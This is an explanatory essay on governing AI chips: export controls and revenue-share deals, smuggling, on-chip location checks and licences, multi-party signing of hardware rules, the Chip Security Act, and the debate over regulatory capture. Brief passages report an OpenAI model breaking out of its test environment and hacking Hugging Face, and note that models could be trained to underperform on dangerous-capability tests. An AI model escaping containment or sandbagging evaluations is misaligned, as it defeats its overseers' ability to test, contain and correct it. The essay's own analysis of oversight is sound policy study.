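One of Barnett's cheaper proposals is to sell fewer AI chips to small buyers and let them rent time on chips in large data centres instead. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, and small companies could still use the hardware. But the rule would also send those companies to Amazon, Google and other cloud providers, some of which build AI models that compete with theirs. The cloud providers would have a commercial reason to support the rule because it would bring them customers.

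## Can control over AI chips be kept out of any one party's hands?

Whoever decides which companies and countries get AI chips could stop a dangerous project, but could also deny chips to a rival, reward a friend or charge for permission. Chip production is concentrated, which makes chips easy to count but also makes control over them worth capturing. The United States currently has most of that control.

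### How states turn chokepoints into weapons

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose work inspired the idea of a "Chokepoint State", observed that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, since each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Many people had expected global networks to spread power instead, because everyone would come to depend on everyone else.

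One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil. A state gains little from authority over a hub if it lacks the laws and officials to exploit it. Countries that fear losing access also have a reason to build their own hub, as China is trying to do with chips.

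Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology, and manufacturers that depend on that technology comply. Export controls mostly take effect when a company sells or ships a chip, but an on-chip mechanism (hardware or firmware that reports on or limits the chip's use) could extend both of Farrell and Newman's effects over the chip's whole working life.

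### Permission for a share of the revenue

In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era rule capping how much computing power companies could send to many countries. That left more to individual decisions and deals. In April it had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. It reversed that decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president.

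In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes the arrangement as legally contested. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids fees for export licence applications. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

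In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, this time for a 25% share. The following month, the government put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Chips going from Taiwan to China could be sent through the United States and taxed there, which made the 25% share look like an import duty. In December 2026 the government was still allowing H200 sales to China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

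The administration argued that the H20 was well behind the best American chips, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on US technology and take business from Huawei. This argument is less convincing while Huawei can't meet demand, because an American chip sold in China is then more likely to add to the country's computing power than to replace a Chinese chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the H20 decision to negotiations over Chinese rare earths, which American manufacturers needed.

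None of these reasons explains the payment. Giving the Treasury 15% of the price does not make a chip that endangers national security any safer, and there is little reason to require a licence for a chip that poses no such danger. The payment also gives the government a reason to approve more sales, since a 25% share of $10 billion in sales would bring in $2.5 billion. This is closer to an abuse of power than to corruption, because the money goes to the Treasury. Congress created export licensing to protect security and serve foreign policy, not to raise money.

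Nvidia also lobbied successfully in Congress in 2025, leading a campaign, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The act would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones.

Nvidia's relations with the White House remain close. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Trump had phoned him twice during his brief absence as chief executive. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Such contacts are consistent with capture, but the president may simply agree with Huang that selling more chips abroad is good for the country. The April 2025 ban shows that Nvidia does not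 always get what it wants.

### Smuggling and the bureau that looks for it

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, enforces export controls on everything from machine tools to AI chips. It had roughly 600 staff and a budget of about $190 million in 2025, and Congress raised the budget by about a quarter for 2026. In 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, although many smuggled chips pass through Southeast Asia.

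In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. In March 2026 it charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (see also Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Prosecutors also allege that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert its technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

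If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,000 chips. That many H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in about six months. The prosecutions don't show how much smuggling the bureau has missed, though Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the senators he believed smuggling was happening. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to know "why our government let him do that".

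Rewards for informants would help an understaffed bureau by bringing in evidence that inspectors don't have to find themselves. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create such rewards, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

### What a chip could report or refuse

On-chip mechanisms could do some of this work automatically. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain how a chip could prove roughly where it is:

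1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable message.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.
4. Other landmarks do the same, and their results together narrow down the location.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Malaysia, and one of them responds to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 6 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the signal can have covered at most 1,800 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 900 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur and can't be in China, which is about twice as far away. A slow response proves much less, because the network may have been busy. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat a chip as being in a forbidden place unless its response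 times rule that out.

The method fails if the owner can copy the secret key out of the chip, since a different chip in Malaysia could then respond in place of one in China. Someone could also tamper with the landmarks' clocks. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years.

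A location check only provides information, while a renewable licence could stop the chip. The licence is a small digital file that allows a set number of clock cycles. For example, 13 million billion cycles would last about 90 days on a chip running continuously at 1.7 billion cycles per second. A meter inside the chip counts the cycles, and when they run out the chip slows down or stops until its owner installs a new licence. Smugglers could still steal a chip, but it would soon be useless without renewals.

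To prevent forgery, the licensing body signs each licence file, and the chip checks the signature. The file also includes the chip's own number, so it won't work on any other chip, and a serial number that must be higher than the last one, so it can't be reused. The chip can check all this without an internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. A government, however, could use such licences to shut down computers it doesn't own.

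Neither mechanism shows what a chip is computing. Checking whether the chip complies with a rule, such as a limit on training, requires a way to observe its calculations without revealing the owner's secrets.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for keeping control over AI chips out of any one party's hands. It puts the AI chip, its memory and a small second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can read all the data and instructions going in and out.

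If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign statements that anyone would believe. The circuit could also disable the chip permanently by burning out tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

The guarantee processor could either report on a chip's use or enforce rules about it. Suppose a treaty limits training to 10²⁴ operations and a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations, and together they produce a signed statement that the total was below the limit. Inspectors learn that the developer complied without learning the exact total or how the model works. The processors could also enforce a rule, for example by stopping a training run at the limit unless the model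 passes a safety test.

Some rules couldn't be checked this way. For example, when someone uses a chip to search software for security flaws, the chip can't detect whether they mean to repair the flaws or exploit them. Developers might also train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and the design doesn't solve that problem.

The rules will need to change, so the processors accept updates. Each update lasts for a limited time, perhaps three months, after which the processor stops working unless its owner installs the next one. This prevents owners from keeping an old, looser set of rules. The processors accept a new rule only if the required parties have signed it. Those parties could be anyone from the processor's owner to a group of governments, depending on how the makers set up the processors.

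### How many signatures should a change need?

Suppose five governments hold signing keys. Each has a 10% chance of being willing to help loosen the rules in secret, and a 20% chance of refusing to sign a change that the world needs. If the governments decide independently, the risks are:

| Signatures needed | Secret loosening succeeds | Needed change fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
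| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

The low numbers that make three signatures look like a good compromise depend on the five governments acting independently, as with several approvers in one country. If three of them are allies, they could rewrite the rules for the other two, for example to slow down a type of chip used mainly by one of their rivals. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. In their basic design, a small group of states or blocs must all sign every new rule.

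Expiring updates make a veto more powerful than it is in most treaties. If one government refuses to sign, the old rules expire and every chip stops. That government could demand almost anything in return for its signature. It would have even more leverage if it had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running without the update, because only its rivals' computers would shut down.

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting fewer parties extend the rules already in force, but this creates a way to loosen rules secretly. Suppose the United States, China and a bloc of other countries all sign a stricter limit on training. If one signature can extend the old version, any of them could quietly extend it for chips in a hidden data centre, and those chips could not detect the new limit. Requiring two signatures would make this harder, but any two of the three could then refuse an extension to force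 concessions from the third.

One remedy is to keep each party's signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the party can't sign two conflicting versions. Researchers still need to study how this would work in practice. Another remedy is a permanent fallback that allows small computations and some approved uses, such as running models the parties have judged safe. A hospital could then keep using its AI system during a dispute, though developers would have to stop training new frontier models. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be very difficult to build into early versions.

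The parties could also do without enforceable rules and use the chips only to report. Aarne and Petrie think that this would probably make an agreement more stable, and their simple model shows why. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to a government, and winning a race for AI dominance be worth W. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance of winning after being first to break the agreement, then breaking it is worth

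W × (1 − d) × p

With W at 1.5, d at 10% and p at 75%, this comes to 1.01, so a government would be almost indifferent between cheating and keeping the agreement. If its rival could respond faster and p fell to 60%, the value would drop to 0.81, and the government would do better to keep the agreement. The rival can respond as soon as it detects the breach if chips only report, but if they enforce rules, its own chips would still block training, which gives the government that cheated a longer lead.

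But a report of a breach doesn't help a country too weak to respond. Smaller states might therefore prefer enforceable rules, which even a superpower could not cancel alone. A superpower could still start making chips without the mechanism, though this would take time and others might notice.

### Who makes the chip, and who holds the keys?

All of this assumes that each chip contains the agreed design. The guarantee processor checks signatures against public keys that the manufacturer installs during assembly. A factory that secretly installed its own government's keys in place of the others' would let that government change the rules alone.

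Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each bloc in the factories and having someone other than the manufacturer test the processors. Buyers would get chips at random, so that nobody could arrange to receive a doctored batch. Inspectors would also take apart about one finished device in a thousand. They would have a 63% chance of finding at least one doctored device if a factory had doctored 1,000, but under a 10% chance if it had doctored 100. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run than at protecting a secret model, because a thief might need to compromise only one device to copy the model.

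Publishing the design would let any government look for hidden weaknesses, but experts can miss a subtle one. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They think governments may have to design the enclosure together from scratch, because physical defences are harder to check than software.

If the blocs can't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Every chip would contain both and would lock if their outputs differed. Neither side could loosen the rules through a hidden flaw in its own processor, but either could lock the chip by changing its processor's output. Requiring every party's signature creates the same dilemma.

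Control over AI chips is far from shared today. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the security features that on-chip mechanisms need, and these rely on keys permanently built into the chip during manufacture. Building on these features would be the quickest way to introduce on-chip mechanisms, but other countries would then have to trust an American company that must obey American law.

### What engineers could build now

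Ansari reviewed published research on 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated how close each was to use. The ones that would divide control among governments were the least ready:

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection, export controls | Usable now |
| Location checks by software | Near-term engineering |
| Counting operations on the chip, off-switches, flexible guarantees | Needs research and development |
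| Several parties signing before a training run starts | Speculative |

Shared signing has a low rating even though cryptographers have long known how to require several signatures, and some banks and cryptocurrency companies do it routinely. Nobody has built a prototype that controls AI training this way, or settled what should happen if one signatory doesn't answer.

Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the full on-chip mechanisms, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another 4 years. By then, falling compute needs could have made small unmonitored clusters a serious problem. These ratings come from reading other people's proposals rather than running new tests, so a determined company or government might move faster.

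Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering with a chip's enclosure to leave traces that inspectors can find later, much as they check seals on nuclear material. A state laboratory might manage to open one enclosure and alter the chip, but doing the same to thousands would be extremely expensive. A government that plants a weakness in the design or at the factory is a more serious threat, since this would affect every chip.

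### The view from countries that import chips

Countries that buy AI chips have good reason to dislike an off-switch that others control. A quarrel between the United States and China could shut down a bank's computers in Brazil. Ansari points out that nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can't shut down a country's reactors remotely. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute could be seriously abused, and they rely mainly on requiring the consent of several major states to prevent this. That requirement would do little to reassure a country whose interests none of those states shares.

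Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, nevertheless favours on-chip mechanisms. He argues that restricting access to models and chips pushes people in poorer countries towards smuggled hardware and unsupervised systems. He cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud data centres with the processors AI needs. He proposes that regional organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur check the chips and handle disputes. Importing countries would then take part in verification, but they would have a say over the rules only if their organisation also held a signing key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a key.

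China has objected more strongly. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in advanced chips. Nobody has published evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. The complaint also suited China's policy of getting its companies to buy domestic chips. But the worry is reasonable for future chips, since some American proposals would add ways to locate or disable them.

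Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them. Its security chief argued that any built-in way to disable a chip would help hackers and hostile governments. This is a good argument against an off-switch with a single key, but a weaker one against a check that only reports location. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers.

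### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the proposal closest to becoming law, would require location checks on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original version gave exporters 180 days to add the checks and required them to report any diversion or tampering.

The House Rules Committee's later *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also let an exporter rely on periodic inspections, landmark servers, or certificates from an American-headquartered company that has secure control of the chips. A certificate from the company that operates the chips is much weaker evidence than a response from the chip itself. The commerce secretary could approve further methods. This flexibility would spare companies from redesigning their chips, but it would also give the secretary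 discretion that they could lobby him to use.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, argues that location checks would let the government approve more exports, because it could tell whether the chips had stayed where they should. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that a tracking feature could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Either could be right, depending on how the chips are tracked. Timing how long a chip takes to send a signed reply reveals little beyond the chip's rough location, but a feature that accepts outside commands is more dangerous.

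In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have already demonstrated timing-based location checks on Nvidia's H100, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced software for customers to monitor their chips across several sites. If Foster's account is accurate, lawmakers who had only the association's public statement would have been misled about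 whether the bill was practical. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company gains in the same way from what Congress doesn't know.

A House committee approved the bill in March 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that its chances improved in November, after reports that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, The Business Times reports, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

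The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. A ban would give the president less to bargain with than licensing does, because he could not approve a sale in return for a share of the revenue. The Chip Security Act would still leave one government in charge of the location checks, and other countries would have to trust the Commerce Department to use the results only to catch smugglers.

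## Does the risk of capture count against regulating AI?

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously still distrust plans to regulate it. Their case runs roughly like this:

1. People who enforce rules follow their own incentives.
2. Those incentives favour established companies, armed forces and results before the next election.
3. Rules strong enough to stop dangerous AI need strong powers behind them.
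4. Such powers tend to grow and to outlast their purpose.
5. Regulation may therefore add more danger than it removes.

Few critics argue for every step, and some of them accept milder rules.

### What governments would do with the rules

Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) therefore expects governments to neglect that harm, as he thinks they have neglected debt and climate change. He expects them to care much more about beating rival armies and pleasing well-organised groups. He points out that governments cracked down on civilian uses of nuclear technology while racing one another to build bombs.

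When OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested he might have meant the effect on jobs. Other senators wanted royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks.

Even a successful campaign can produce a law that later works against its purpose. In the 1970s the environmental movement won strong US laws, including one that makes federal agencies study a project's effects before approving it. According to Tabarrok, that law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so it slows the move away from fossil fuels. This is good evidence that this can happen, but he doesn't estimate how much damage the law has prevented.

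In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) imagines how regulation could misdirect safety work. A safety researcher at an AI company suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to work instead on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator won't approve the model otherwise. In another story, a small group can't get permission for a harmless experiment, while the arms maker Lockheed Martin gets its computing time approved because the rules suit requests like its own. The stories are illustrations rather than evidence, but they show how rules could have these effects without bribery or ill will. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, calls the entanglement of government and industry the most imminent risk, and notes that dominant companies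 can profit from alarm about AI.

One commenter on Tabarrok's essay asked why anyone would then trust companies, which care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies weigh the future better than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust his soil, since that would lower the price of the farm.

But the farmer bears that loss himself. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners could lose at most a twentieth of that amount, so they have little financial reason to prevent the rest. Tabarrok concedes that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, but he wants a reason to believe that governments would improve them.

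Leaving companies unregulated also wouldn't keep governments out of AI. Another commenter pointed out that governments can build it anyway, and that stopping them would take regulation. Tabarrok's worry still applies to rules that slow companies but exempt the military, because they would speed up the most frightening uses relative to the rest. That is a reason to oppose the exemption, though governments may refuse to pass the rules without it.

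### How much power would enforcement need?

The longer a ban on advanced AI has to last, the more power it takes to enforce. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, compares the problem to tax havens. Governments would collect more tax if no country undercut the others, but some do because low taxes attract money. A country that broke a worldwide AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does, so he thinks only something like a world government could maintain the ban for long.

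That government would have to watch more people every year. Barnett uses an estimate that training an AI with human-level abilities might eventually take only 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two or three years, so a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive might delay such training by only a decade. Better training methods would lower the cost further, and stopping researchers from sharing them would mean policing what people normally consider free speech. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that enforcing a global pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny so much that even a successful pause would do more harm than good.

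In September 2026 the economist Robin Hanson extended the argument to rules that fall short of a pause. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. A regulator that started with a few large companies would have to supervise more and more organisations just to keep the same abilities under control. No clear line separates AI from other software, so Hanson fears the regulator could end up supervising most computing. He accepts that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies.

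One reader replied to Matthew Barnett that countries would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. He may be right about the danger, but governments would either abandon the pause without creating a police state, or create one and perhaps make the pause hold. Critics therefore can't count the full harm of both outcomes against the same pause.

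The dispute resurfaced in July 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its proposal, Plan A, would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Governments would track AI chips, and the United States and China could each shut down the other's chips.

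The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, compares the chip rules to US rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but hasn't produced a police state. This is a good answer while dangerous training needs large numbers of specialised chips, but a weaker one to Hanson, who worries about what happens when it no longer needs them. Alexander accepts that the plan might eventually require a tax on ordinary computers or changes to their chips.

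*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, finds more danger in the inspection of data centres. If the whole economy runs on AI, officials who can read what passes through the data centres can read almost everything. The plan promises privacy for some consumer use, but according to the critique there are few ways to hold either government to it.

The policy researcher Séb Krier objects that state power enabled past horrors more often than commerce did, and that Plan A's checks would catch countries that break the deal but not officials who abuse it. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that a US president can already take over an AI company under the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 supports this. Still, Anthropic had to carry out that order itself and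 could have challenged it in court, whereas a president with an off-switch would not need the company's cooperation.

### Would the powers ever lapse?

Germany paused nuclear energy for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the pause became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Matthew Barnett expects an AI pause to be extended in the same way if companies must prove their models safe before it can end, because nobody knows how to do that. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

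His other examples are less discouraging. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombining DNA, and the US government's 2014 pause on research that makes viruses more dangerous also ended. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty that still bans tests above ground, and few people regret that the ban has lasted.

A more serious worry is that a bad rule will last. Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in a poor arrangement. He has since joined OpenAI, which such rules would bind, to build a policy team (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

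Barnett himself is sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for releasing powerful systems. But a licensing office makes many detailed decisions, and somebody stands to gain financially from each one.

### Which rules are harder to capture?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote Plan A, granted in his replies to Tabarrok that regulation often goes badly, but he thought unregulated development would be worse. He argued that surgery often goes badly too, but doctors still operate on patients who would otherwise die.

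The approach most popular with policymakers in 2024 was to test models and fix the problems found. Kokotajlo thought this approach had a high risk of capture and could become a "selective pause" that spared the large companies. A plain pause would be harder to capture because it leaves fewer details to bargain over, but a single exemption for national security could still produce the result Tabarrok fears.

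At a minimum, Kokotajlo wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do. They would also have to publish their reasons for believing that those systems have the intended goals and limits. A company can't reward an official for keeping quiet about something it has already published, and its rivals have a reason to look for errors in what it publishes.

Companies can still escape such a duty if the law defines it too narrowly. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that key limitations in the EU's reporting duty could let similar incidents go unreported unless regulators interpret the law according to its purpose.

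Kokotajlo now wants companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that this would make it harder for a president to have AI systems secretly trained to obey him. He admits that openness alone would not stop a president who wanted to be a dictator.

### Tyranny without regulation

AI could also make tyranny more likely if nobody regulates it. The computer engineer Wei Dai, who says he has arguably lived under totalitarianism, told Tabarrok's readers that he supports a pause partly because he expects advanced AI to increase that risk. *AI-Enabled Coups* and Fisher's *Liberty by Design* both explain the danger by arguing that the leaders of automated institutions would no longer need other people's consent. A fair comparison therefore counts against regulation only the tyranny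 it adds, minus any it prevents.

### The estimates that decide the matter

Let H be the expected harm without rules. Let s be the share of that harm that the rules would still prevent after companies and officials had bent them, and let A be the harm from misused powers. Flawed rules are better than none if

s × H > A

If capture alone makes the difference between passing and failing this test, it is strong capture.

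Suppose that we measure harm as the risk of a global catastrophe, including a permanent dictatorship, and that misuse of the powers created by the rules adds 3 percentage points to that risk. If the risk without rules is 80%, the rules need to prevent only about 4% of it to be worth having. If it is 10%, they must prevent more than 30% of it. If it is 2%, even perfect rules would add more risk than they removed. The case for rules therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence is near. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the plan, calls doubt that superintelligence is near the loudest objection to it and in some ways the best.

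The share s could also be negative. In one of 1a3orn's stories, the United States shuts down its AI companies and the research moves to countries that care less about safety. If rules had that effect, a larger H would make them worse, so the great danger of unregulated AI would not justify them.

In a reply to Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Richard Ngo warned against drastic action justified by despair. He argued that if the pessimists are right, we probably lose anyway, so our best hope is that they are wrong, in which case drastic action could do great damage. Suppose harsh rules would cut the risk from 80% to 78% if the pessimists are right, but raise it from 10% to 15% if they are wrong. Someone 70% sure the pessimists are right would expect the rules to remove 1.4 percentage points of risk and add 1.5, so she should oppose them.

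That result depends on how little the rules help in the grim case. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause at the right moment would improve humanity's chances by at least ten points. Matthew Barnett, who put the risk at not much more than 10%, found it hard to see how any policy could do that. He proposed a lower bar for people who care mainly about those alive today: a one-year delay would need to reduce the risk by at least 0.7 points, because about 0.7% of the population dies each year. This assumes that AI would otherwise prevent all those deaths, so the true bar is probably lower.

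In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, makes a rough and optimistic estimate that after an AI accident, politics would be as likely to turn a good plan into regulation that does permanent damage as into good regulation, with a 50% chance of each. In antra's view, only a deep pessimist would take that bet.

Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A, and thinks AI systems will more likely than not escape human control if the current race continues. Those figures imply a large s, but only if governments adopt something close to the plan. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could pass the parts that concentrate power, such as a ban on new models that anyone can download, and leave out the parts that spread it.

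History gives some reason to expect s to be positive for ordinary safety rules, since Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. But they studied national agencies, none of which had to police computing worldwide, so we know much less about A for a long global pause.

H is the same whichever rule a government considers, but s and A differ from one rule to another. Suppose a public reporting duty prevents 3% of the harm and its misuse adds 0.1 points of risk, while a long global pause prevents half the harm and adds 8 points. The net reduction in risk would be:

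| Rule | If the risk without rules is 10% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting duty | 0.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Long global pause | −3 points | 32 points |

An optimist and a pessimist who accepted these invented figures would disagree completely about the pause, but both would support the reporting duty.
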